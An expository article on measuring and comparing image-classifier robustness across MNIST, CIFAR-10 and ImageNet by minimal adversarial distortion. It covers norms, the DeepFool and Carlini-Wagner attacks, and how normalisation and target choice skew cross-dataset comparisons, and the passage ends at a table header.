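# Comparing the robustness of image classifiers across datasets by the smallest adversarial distortion

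## What minimal adversarial distortion measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier returns a different label, usually while a person still sees the same thing in it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and posed the search for such an image as the problem of finding the smallest change that switches the label. Researchers soon began to use the size of that change as a measure of robustness. The larger it is, the more robust the classifier is at that image.

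Most of the measurements come from three public datasets. MNIST holds handwritten digits, 0 to 9, in greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle at 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes of photographs and no single image size, because researchers crop or rescale the photographs to fit the network. An image has 150,528 values at 224 × 224 pixels and 268,203 at 299 × 299. Researchers usually scale each value to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) does. The size of a distortion depends on this scale, since a brightness change of 0.1 becomes 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

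### From one image to an average

Write x for an image with d values, K for the class count (the number of labels the classifier can give) and f_k(x) for the score that the classifier gives to label k. The classifier returns the label with the highest score; call it c. A change δ is a list of d numbers to add to the image, and ‖δ‖ stands for its size. The minimal adversarial distortion of x is then

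Δ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the classifier's label for x + δ is not c.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) adds the condition that x + δ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) omits this condition from its definition. The condition can increase the smallest distance but never reduce it, because it removes candidates from the search.

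A dataset's score is the average of Δ(x) over its test images, though the details vary between papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first divide each distance by the length of the image, so a score of 0.02 means a change of 2 percent of the image's length. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) averages the distances without dividing them. Papers also differ in how they treat images that the classifier already gets wrong. The definition above measures from the classifier's own label, even if that label is wrong. Carlini and Wagner measure from the correct label, and they note that a classifier with 80 percent accuracy then has a distance of 0 on a fifth of its images. This hardly matters on MNIST, where even simple networks misclassify only 1 or 2 percent of images. But GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network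 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, misclassified 31.3 percent, so measuring from the correct label would set almost a third of its distances to zero.

An attack is a procedure that searches for a suitable δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the image receives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, called the target label. Δ(x) is the untargeted distance, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels also has its own targeted distance. Carlini and Wagner summarise these targeted distances as a best case (the easiest wrong label), an average case (a wrong label drawn at random) and a worst case (the hardest wrong label). If the attack is perfect and the image is correctly labelled, the best case equals Δ(x).

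### How to size a change

The definition does not specify which norm ‖δ‖ is, and the literature uses several. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Changing one greyscale pixel from black (0) to white (1) has size 1 in all three norms. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.01 has an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 0.28 and an L∞ size of 0.01.

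The last two numbers differ by a factor of 28, which is √784. No entry of δ exceeds ‖δ‖∞, so each squared entry is at most ‖δ‖∞², and there are d of them. Adding them up and taking the root gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

with equality when every value changes by the same amount. A fixed change per value therefore becomes a longer and longer Euclidean change as images grow. The table works this out for a change of 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

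| Images | Values per image (d) | √d | L2 size of a 1/255 change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 518 | 2.03 |

This can change the result of a comparison. Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root mean square, which is the L2 size divided by √d. Their MNIST networks averaged between 0.058 and 0.14, while AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, averaged 0.0065 on 64 images that all had the same target label. By this measure, the changes that fool AlexNet are roughly 9 to 22 times smaller. Without the division, the MNIST averages become L2 sizes of 1.6 to 3.9. AlexNet's becomes about 2.5, which is within the MNIST range, if its figure averages over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image.

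### The distance for a linear classifier

For one family of classifiers the minimal distortion has an exact formula, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive as the basis of their attack. A linear classifier computes each score as f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of d weights and b_k is a constant. Suppose that it labels x as c, and take one rival label k. Adding δ to the image raises the score of k relative to that of c by (w_k − w_c) · δ. For k to draw level, this has to cover the existing gap:

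(w_k − w_c) · δ ≥ f_c(x) − f_k(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖w_k − w_c‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. So any δ that closes the gap must satisfy

‖δ‖₂ ≥ |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂.

A δ that points along w_k − w_c reaches this value exactly. Geometrically, it is the straight-line distance from x to the flat boundary where c and k tie. (To change the label, δ has to go a hair beyond.) An untargeted attack may cross whichever boundary is nearest, and therefore

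Δ(x) = the minimum of |f_k(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖w_k − w_c‖₂ over the K − 1 rivals k.

Giving the same classifier an extra label can lower this minimum and can never raise it.

Take a toy image of two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, both at 0.5, and a classifier with three labels:

f_A = x₁ + 1.5,  f_B = 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 3,  f_C = 1.6.

The scores at this image are 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.6 for C. The classifier returns A and ranks C second.

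| Rival | Score gap to A | Weight difference | L2 distance | L∞ distance | L0 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | (3, 4) | 1.0 / 5 = 0.20 | 1.0 / 7 ≈ 0.14 | 1 pixel |
| C | 0.4 | (−1, 0) | 0.4 / 1 = 0.40 | 0.4 / 1 = 0.40 | 1 pixel |

In L2, moving the pixels to (0.62, 0.66) makes the scores of A and B equal at 2.12, and moving them to (0.10, 0.50) makes the scores of A and C equal at 1.6. The targeted distances are 0.20 for B and 0.40 for C. The untargeted distance is the smaller of these, 0.20, and the average over the two targets is 0.30. The runner-up label C is the harder target because its score, though initially close to A's, gains on it slowly as the pixels change, while B's score starts far below A's but gains on it quickly.

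With three or more labels, a targeted attack has to raise its target's score above that of every other label, not just c, so the formula for a single rival gives only a lower bound on the distance. The bound is exact in the toy case because the third label trails at both points. The untargeted distance is exact in general, because a third label that overtook c on the way to the nearest boundary would have a nearer boundary with c.

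The other two distance columns follow from the same argument. For L∞, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the Euclidean length in the denominator with the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is 7 for B and 1 for C. For L0, k pixels can change a linear score by at most the sum of the k largest single-pixel effects, so one adds up pixels, largest effect first, until they close the gap. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this counting rule to bound networks. A single pixel is enough for either rival here, so L0 does not distinguish B from C.

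The L∞ version also shows how image size affects the distance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that changing each of n inputs by ε can move a linear score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε while its effect grows with n. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST image. With the same score gap and typical weight difference, the L∞ distance would be 192 times smaller on ImageNet, and the L2 distance about 14 times smaller (for weight differences of equal magnitude). Training does not hold weights fixed as the number of inputs grows, so these exact factors should not be expected in real networks, but the formula gives no reason to expect equal distances either.

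### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

Deep networks are not linear, and no closed formula gives their minimal distortion, but researchers can bound it from above and below. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines both bounds. The size of the change that a successful attack finds, called its attack distance, is an upper bound. For example, an adversarial example at distance 0.5 proves that the minimum is 0.5 or less. A lower bound is a radius within which no adversarial example exists, and establishing one requires a proof about every possible change within that radius.

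Attacks give upper bounds on the minimal distortion, and certified methods give lower bounds. A poor attack overestimates the distortion and makes a classifier look more robust than it is. A certified method usually replaces the network with a simpler approximation whose outputs include everything the network could output for changes up to some size. If the original label scores highest in all of these outputs, no change up to that size can alter the classification. If it does not, the true network may still be safe, so the certified radius tends to be too small. On ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reported certified lower bounds in L∞ that were 1.5 to 5 times below the attack's upper bound for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples.

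Exact values would show which bound is loose, but they take a lot of computation. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Such a network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off, but there are many possible on-off patterns, and an exact solver may have to rule them out one by one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tried to compute exact values for an MNIST network with 24 hidden neurons in each layer and fewer than 100 in all. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong labels, they started from the result of Carlini and Wagner's attack and used a solver to repeatedly halve the interval containing the minimum until they knew it to within 0.001.

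In L∞, 38 of the 90 searches finished. On those, the attack distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038. The attack thus came close to the minimum on average, although in many individual cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent lower than the attack distance. The finished searches were also the easier ones. The attack distance averaged 0.063 over all 90, so the searches that ran out of time mostly had larger distances.

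Tjeng and colleagues computed exact values two to three orders of magnitude faster by writing the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which a 0-or-1 variable represents the state of each undecided ReLU. Averaged over 100 MNIST images, the best certified lower bound in L∞ was less than half the exact minimum. Together with the result of Carlini and colleagues, this suggests that on small MNIST networks a strong attack finds a distortion fairly close to the exact minimum, while a certified bound is well below it. The attack may not do as well on an ImageNet network with thousands of times as many units, and exact solvers can't be used to check at that size.

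Later solvers have extended this limit but not removed it. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) found minimal-distortion problems manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks, because such problems place no limit on the region to search. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes the same choice between approximate bounds and more computation, since exact verification is NP-hard (no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case). In L0, the number of pixel combinations adds to the computation, as a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Deng and colleagues nevertheless proved that no five-pixel change alters the label in 87.2 percent of their candidate cases on fully connected networks, against 42.5 percent for the strongest earlier method. Their images came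 from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

### Robust accuracy at a fixed size

Most benchmarks fix a distortion size ε in advance instead of searching for the minimum. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under every change up to ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as the fraction of images for which the smallest distortion that makes the classifier's label wrong is larger than ε. One set of these minimal distances therefore gives robust accuracy at every ε, and their mean is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε.

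Robustness is easier to verify at a fixed ε, because a small search region leaves many ReLUs provably on or off. Tjeng and colleagues used this approach on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and ran out of time on only 0.31 percent of images. But the result for each image is only yes or no. Siedel and colleagues give the example of one classifier that resists changes up to just below ε on every image and another that resists no changes at all. Both have a robust accuracy of 0 percent, although their mean adversarial distances differ greatly.

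The average also loses information about how distortions vary across images. Suppose that four test images have minimal distortions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 under one classifier and 0.3 each under another. Both means are 0.3. At ε = 0.2, the first classifier is robust on one of the four images and the second on all four. At ε = 0.5, the first is still robust on one and the second on none.

Robust accuracy is also hard to compare across datasets, because researchers customarily pick a different ε for each. Tjeng and colleagues tested one small network design, with the same robust training method, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 in L∞, the exact error under attack was 4.38 percent. On CIFAR-10 they used an ε about 13 times smaller, 2/255, and the error was still roughly 50 percent. Much of that error was present without an attack, since the CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 39 percent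 of unmodified images.

Tjeng and colleagues write that an increase in mean minimal distortion or robust accuracy indicates an improvement in robustness. That is reasonable for two classifiers tested on the same images under the same norm. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) extends this interpretation across datasets. It reports a mean distortion of 0.089 for 900 adversarial examples against a small MNIST network and 0.0107 for 112 against VGG16, an ImageNet network, and concludes that ImageNet networks are vulnerable to much subtler changes. However, the two cases also differ in the number of rival labels, the number of values per image and the images themselves, and both averages use distances found by attacks, which may exceed the minimal distortion. A larger average on one dataset therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifier is more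 robust.

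## DeepFool's comparison of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two papers from 2015 report average distortions for both MNIST and ImageNet. In the first, *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) attacked three classifiers: a logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat on ImageNet. They made 125 adversarial examples for each, using only images that the classifier labelled correctly. The attacks were targeted, with a wrong label drawn at random for every MNIST digit. On ImageNet, they paired 25 photographs with five randomly drawn target labels. They note that trying every label to find the easiest would take too much computation on ImageNet.

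The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distortion's pixel values, on the 0-to-255 scale, as Tabacof and Valle reported them. The last column converts the standard deviation to an L2 size on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Classifier | Mean | Standard deviation | Values per image | Implied L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (MNIST) | 30.7 ± 4.3 | 18.3 ± 11.3 | 784 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional network (MNIST) | 27.5 ± 2.1 | 23.0 ± 9.4 | 784 | 2.5 |
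| OverFeat (ImageNet) | 118.4 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 2.0 | 146,523 | 2.9 |

The means cannot be the sizes of the changes, because brightening a photograph by 118 out of 255 would be obvious, and Tabacof and Valle describe the original and altered images as virtually indistinguishable. The 118.4 is probably ImageNet's average pixel value, which their preprocessing subtracts. They may have added it back when they converted the distortions to the 0-to-255 scale. Only the standard deviations can therefore be used to compare the sizes of the changes, and OverFeat's is 10 to 12 times smaller than those of the MNIST classifiers.

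But the standard deviation measures the change per value, like the root mean square that Szegedy and colleagues used. Multiplying it by √d gives the L2 sizes in the last column, assuming the true mean change is close to zero. By L2 size, fooling OverFeat takes the largest change of the three.

Tabacof and Valle judged the MNIST classifiers more resilient because the MNIST distortions looked larger and because OverFeat's adversarial images kept their wrong labels under relatively stronger random noise. However, they scaled this noise to the distortion of each image, so at the same nominal level OverFeat received roughly a tenth as much noise per value. Neither reason separates the classifier's robustness from the size of the image.

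### How DeepFool searches

In the second paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced DeepFool, an untargeted attack. It applies the exact formula for linear classifiers to a nonlinear network, and repeats the calculation to correct the error. Let c be the label of the original image. Each round starts from the current image xᵢ and has four steps.

1. Compute every label's score f_k(xᵢ) and its gradient ∇f_k(xᵢ), the list of rates at which the score changes with each pixel value.
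2. Treat the scores as linear, with these rates as weights, and use the linear formula to get the distance to the boundary with each rival.
3. Pick the rival l with the smallest distance and step straight to its boundary: rᵢ = (∇f_l − ∇f_c) · |f_l − f_c| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_c‖₂².
4. Stop if the network's label has changed. Otherwise start again from xᵢ + rᵢ.

DeepFool's estimated distortion r is the sum of its steps. These steps only reach the decision boundary, where two classes tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02 to cross it. On their networks, the search took fewer than three iterations on average.

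The procedure is greedy: each round takes the step that looks shortest from where the image is now and never reconsiders the earlier ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say themselves that it may therefore miss the minimum. Take two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and suppose that after changes of u and v the score of label A exceeds that of label B by

0.4 − u − 5v².

At the starting point, the lead is 0.4. It falls at rate 1 as the first pixel brightens and doesn't initially change as the second brightens. DeepFool therefore changes only the first pixel. A change of 0.4 immediately produces a tie, and the overshoot increases it to 0.408. Changing the pixels by 0.1 and 0.245 would also produce a tie, but at a Euclidean distance of only 0.26. DeepFool misses this smaller change because the second pixel has a large effect only once it has moved, which the gradient at the starting point doesn't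 reflect.

Later measurements showed errors of this kind on real networks. The smallest possible L2 change ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) checked DeepFool against both conditions in *SuperDeepFool*. On ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 network, many of DeepFool's changes still fooled the network after being shrunk by almost a tenth, so they had gone well past the boundary. DeepFool did worse on the angle, measured by a cosine that equals 1 when the change meets the boundary at a right angle. The cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger CIFAR-10 network.

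SuperDeepFool adds a step to DeepFool that brings the perturbation closer to perpendicular to the decision boundary. It lowered the median L2 distance from 0.26 to 0.09 on WRN-28-10, and from 0.31 to 0.09 on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.12 and 0.21 in the same tests. DeepFool therefore overestimated the typical distance by a factor of about three on both networks. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, DeepFool's median was 5.31, compared with 1.26 for the best attack. An error that varies this much between networks can distort a comparison, even one that uses the same attack throughout.

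### The published scores

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their score, the average of ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, for two networks per dataset and repeated the measurement with two older attacks. For ImageNet, they used the validation images.

| Classifier | Dataset | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient | Szegedy and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
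| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

The DeepFool scores drop by roughly a factor of ten at each step from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The MNIST networks score from 41 times as high as the ImageNet networks (the fully connected network against CaffeNet) to 105 times as high (LeNet against GoogLeNet). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are extremely unstable, since a change 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool them, but they do not rank the datasets. Their averages, however, correspond to changes only 370 and 530 times smaller than the image.

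### Dividing by the length of the image

The division corrects for the brightness scale, because moving from a 0-to-1 range to a 0-to-255 range multiplies r and x by the same factor. It also corrects for one effect of image size. If a photograph has four times as many values at the same brightness, the photograph and a perturbation that changes each value by a fixed amount both double in length, so the score stays the same.

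However, the length of an image depends on how bright it is, and brightness has little to do with how easily a classifier confuses two labels. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones has a length of √100 = 10, so a change of L2 size 1 scores 0.10. If we invert the colours and give the classifier an extra first step that inverts them back, every distance to every boundary stays the same. But the image now has 684 white pixels and a length of about 26, so the score falls to 0.038.

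A bright photograph scores much lower still because it is also larger. With all 150,528 values at 0.8, its length is about 310, so the same change of size 1 scores 0.0032. That is about 1/31 of the black-background digit's score, and the difference comes entirely from the images, not the classifiers. Dividing by length also doesn't correct for the effect of contrast on the distances or for misclassified images in the average.

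To estimate how much of the hundredfold ratio comes from dividing by image length, one can multiply the scores by typical lengths. For ImageNet, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives an average length of about 50,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 196 on the 0-to-1 scale.

For MNIST, the image lengths can be estimated from the fast-gradient results. That attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, so its L2 size on MNIST is 28ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also report L∞ scores, which divide by the image's largest value instead of its length. The attack's L∞ scores are 0.26 on LeNet and 0.11 on the fully connected network. The largest value in a digit is about 1, so these scores are roughly ε, and the L2 sizes are about 7.3 and 3.1. Dividing those sizes by the corresponding L2 scores, 1.0 and 0.39, gives image lengths of about 7.3 and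 7.9.

| Classifier | DeepFool score | Approximate image length | Approximate L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 196 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 196 | 0.37 |

The MNIST distances are still larger, but only by a factor of 1.6 to 4, instead of 41 to 105. These figures are rough because multiplying an average ratio by a typical length only approximates the average distance.

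It is also unclear whether x is the image before or after ImageNet's average image is subtracted. In a copy of the released DeepFool code hosted by the GitHub account CausalLearning, the CaffeNet demonstration subtracts this average before the attack. If the published scores divide by the length of x after the subtraction, that length is much smaller. The demonstration for newer networks lists standard deviations of about 0.226 for the pixel values, which would put the length near 88. The ImageNet distances would then be about 0.24 and 0.17, and the MNIST distances 4 to 9 times larger. Either way, most of the hundredfold ratio comes from the denominator.

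The same happens between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the DeepFool scores differ by a factor of 9 to 16. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later used SuperDeepFool to measure L2 distances without dividing by the length of the image, and the median was 0.09 on both datasets. Their results come from different networks and are medians rather than means, so they don't correct the 2015 table, but they show that a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network can have the same typical undivided distance.

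### A weaker attack changes the order

The fast gradient method takes a single step, raising or lowering every pixel value by ε, whichever increases the network's training loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest ε for each network that made it misclassify 90 percent of the images, and applied it to all of them. An image that the network would have misclassified at a tenth of that ε still counts at the full ε. The resulting average mostly reflects the images that are hardest to get misclassified, whereas DeepFool measures the distortion for each image separately.

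All six networks score higher with the fast gradient method than with DeepFool. The scores are 3.5 to 5 times as high for the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, 13 times as high for CaffeNet and 25 times as high for GoogLeNet. This shrinks the ratio of MNIST to ImageNet scores to between 8 and 29. LeNet's score of 1.0 on MNIST means that the change has, on average, the same norm as the image itself, which is too large to count as a slight alteration.

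DeepFool and the fast gradient method rank the robustness of the two ImageNet networks in opposite orders. DeepFool estimates 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, while the fast gradient method estimates 0.035 and 0.047. Both methods give upper bounds on the minimal distortion, so DeepFool's smaller values are closer to the truth for each network. They still don't settle which network is more robust, because DeepFool's error could differ between the two by more than the 40 percent gap in their estimates.

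Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed a similar problem on a single network. They trained NIN further on fast-gradient examples and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient method. DeepFool measured a drop in robustness after the first pass through the data. The fast gradient method did not detect this drop and later overestimated the effect of the training.

### Ten labels or a thousand

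As published, the algorithm compares the distances to all K − 1 other labels in every round. By default, the code in CausalLearning's copy limits the search to ten labels, namely the one the classifier predicts and the nine with the next-highest scores. The CaffeNet demonstration uses this default. The version of DeepFool in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, also defaults to ten candidate labels.

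The ten-label limit excludes nothing on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten labels, but on ImageNet it excludes 990 of the 999 rivals. With the toy classifier from the previous section, a search restricted to the top two labels would miss the nearest rival, B, and return the distance to C, which is twice the true minimum. The limit is less severe in practice, because nine rivals are more likely than one to include the nearest. The code also stops as soon as any of the 1,000 labels scores higher than the original, although each step is always directed toward one of the nine.

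The running times suggest that the 2015 experiments used a limit like this. The fast gradient method needs one gradient per image, while a full DeepFool search on ImageNet needs 1,000 in every round. Yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool took only about ten times as long per image, with 510 milliseconds against 50 on CaffeNet and 800 against 80 on GoogLeNet. On the datasets with ten labels, it took four to six times as long. The times don't prove that the search was limited, because computing many gradients in parallel could also narrow the difference.

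If the limit did apply, the published ImageNet distances are probably somewhat too large. DeepFool's poor angle on more complex networks would tend to inflate them too, while the LeNet scores may be nearer the minimum. Both errors would make ImageNet networks look more robust than they are. Correcting them would widen the gap between ImageNet and MNIST, whereas undoing the division by image length narrows it.

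## Carlini and Wagner's attacks: how the target label and the norm change the comparison

DeepFool moves an image toward whichever wrong label appears nearest, while Carlini and Wagner's attacks aim at one target label at a time. Carlini and Wagner published three such attacks in 2016, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms, to test defensive distillation, a training method that other researchers had proposed as a protection against attacks. Although their aim was not to rank datasets, they ran all three attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported distances to easy, random and hard targets. Their results show how far a comparison between datasets depends on the target label and the norm.

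### How the L2 attack works

The aim is to find the valid image closest to x that the network gives the target label t. Gradient descent cannot work with this condition directly, because a label either changes or doesn't, which leaves no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty that shrinks as the target catches up. Let x′ be the altered image and Z_k(x′) the network's logit for label k, which is its raw score before the final step turns the scores into probabilities. The penalty is

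f(x′) = max( M − Z_t(x′), 0 ), where M is the highest logit among the labels other than t.

It is positive while another label leads and zero once t draws level. The attack then minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),

where the constant c sets how much closing the gap counts against staying close to x. (An optional setting makes the search continue until t leads by a chosen margin. Carlini and Wagner set this margin to zero when they measure distances.)

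The toy classifier from the first section shows what c does. It gives the image the label A, and the L2 distances to B and C are 0.20 and 0.40. With B as the target, a move of length s in the best direction reduces the gap from 1 to 1 − 5s, so the attack minimises s² + c(1 − 5s) until the gap closes. The minimum is at s = 2.5c. If c is 0.04, the search stops at 0.10, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.08, the search just reaches the boundary at 0.20. For any larger c the minimum stays at 0.20, because the penalty is already zero there. With C as the target, the gap is 0.4 − s and the minimum is at s = c/2, so c has to be at least 0.8, ten times the value needed for B.

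The attack therefore runs a binary search on c for each image and target, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. If c is too large, gradient descent reduces the penalty too quickly and ends at a more distant image, though a perfect minimisation would avoid this. Carlini and Wagner found on MNIST that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but at larger distances. Taking the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5 percent of the best available in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent.

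The attack also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so it writes each value as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh w always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. At the end, the attack rounds the values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. If rounding undoes the attack, it searches further by adjusting pixels one at a time.

The choice of penalty matters more than these details. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, some of which used the network's probabilities instead of its logits. A network is usually almost certain of its original label, so small changes to the image barely affect the target's probability. They measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large by the end. On MNIST with random targets, the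 average distance was 3.47 with the logit penalty and 4.35 with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Both figures are well above the 1.76 in the paper's main results for the same kind of target, so they are useful for comparing penalties but not datasets.

### The L0 and L∞ attacks

The number of changed pixels does not vary smoothly, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to reaching the target label, restores the pixel that contributed least, and bars it from changing again. It stops when the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that the final set of changed pixels may not be the smallest possible, because the attack never reconsiders a pixel it has barred.

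The L∞ norm causes a different difficulty because it measures only the largest change to any pixel. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.499, gradient descent lowers the first and may raise the second, then lowers the second and may raise the first in the next step. The L∞ attack avoids this by penalising every change above a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 each time the search gets all the changes below it.

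### Easy, random and hard targets

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner trained networks with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The CIFAR-10 network had wider layers. The networks were 99.5 percent accurate on MNIST and 80 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a pre-trained network that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 labelled correctly. All three of their attacks succeeded every time.

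| Norm | Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
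| L0 (pixels) | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the easiest and hardest targets are chosen from all nine wrong labels. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner call these two columns "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", and it is not certain how they chose the targets.

In L2, the MNIST distance is 4.3 times the ImageNet distance for the easiest target, 1.8 times for a random target and 1.2 times for the hardest. The networks and the attack are the same in all three comparisons, so the choice of target determines whether the MNIST network appears far more robust than the ImageNet network or nearly equal to it.

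The ratio falls because the distances on ImageNet vary much more with the target. The hardest target is 1.9 times as far away as the easiest on MNIST, 3.0 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 times on ImageNet. Comparing different kinds of target can even reverse the order. The distance of 2.22 for the least likely label on ImageNet is larger than the 1.36 for the easiest label on MNIST, which would make Inception v3 look 1.6 times as robust as the MNIST network. This can easily happen when the numbers come from separate papers, one reporting untargeted attacks and the other targeted ones.

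Harder targets instead widen the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet distance is 1.9 times the CIFAR-10 distance for the easiest target, 2.9 times for a random target and 4.4 times for the hardest. Part of the 1.9 ratio comes from the CIFAR-10 network's errors, because an image it already mislabels has a distance of zero for the easiest target.

### How many targets the attack tries

Carlini and Wagner write that, to save computation, they approximated the best and worst cases on ImageNet by choosing 100 target labels at random. This does not match the column headings "Untargeted", which means an attack that accepts any wrong label, and "Least Likely", which means an attack on the label that the network ranks last. The headings may be loose names for the easiest and hardest of the 100 targets. But an earlier version of the paper reports explicitly untargeted attacks on Inception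 v3, with average distortions of 45.5 pixels in L0 and 0.004 in L∞. These are close to the 48 and 0.004 in the later version, which suggests that "Untargeted" is meant literally.

If the 100 target labels were a random sample of the 999 wrong labels, the probability that they include the nearest wrong label would be 100/999, or about 10 percent. When all 999 labels are ordered from nearest to farthest, the 100 sampled labels separate the other 899 into 101 gaps, including one before the first sampled label and one after the last. By symmetry, each gap holds 899/101 = 8.9 labels on average, so the nearest sampled label has an expected rank of 9.9. In general, the nearest of n sampled labels has an expected rank of 1,000/(n + 1).

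| Targets tried, out of 999 | Chance of including the nearest label | Expected rank of the nearest one tried |
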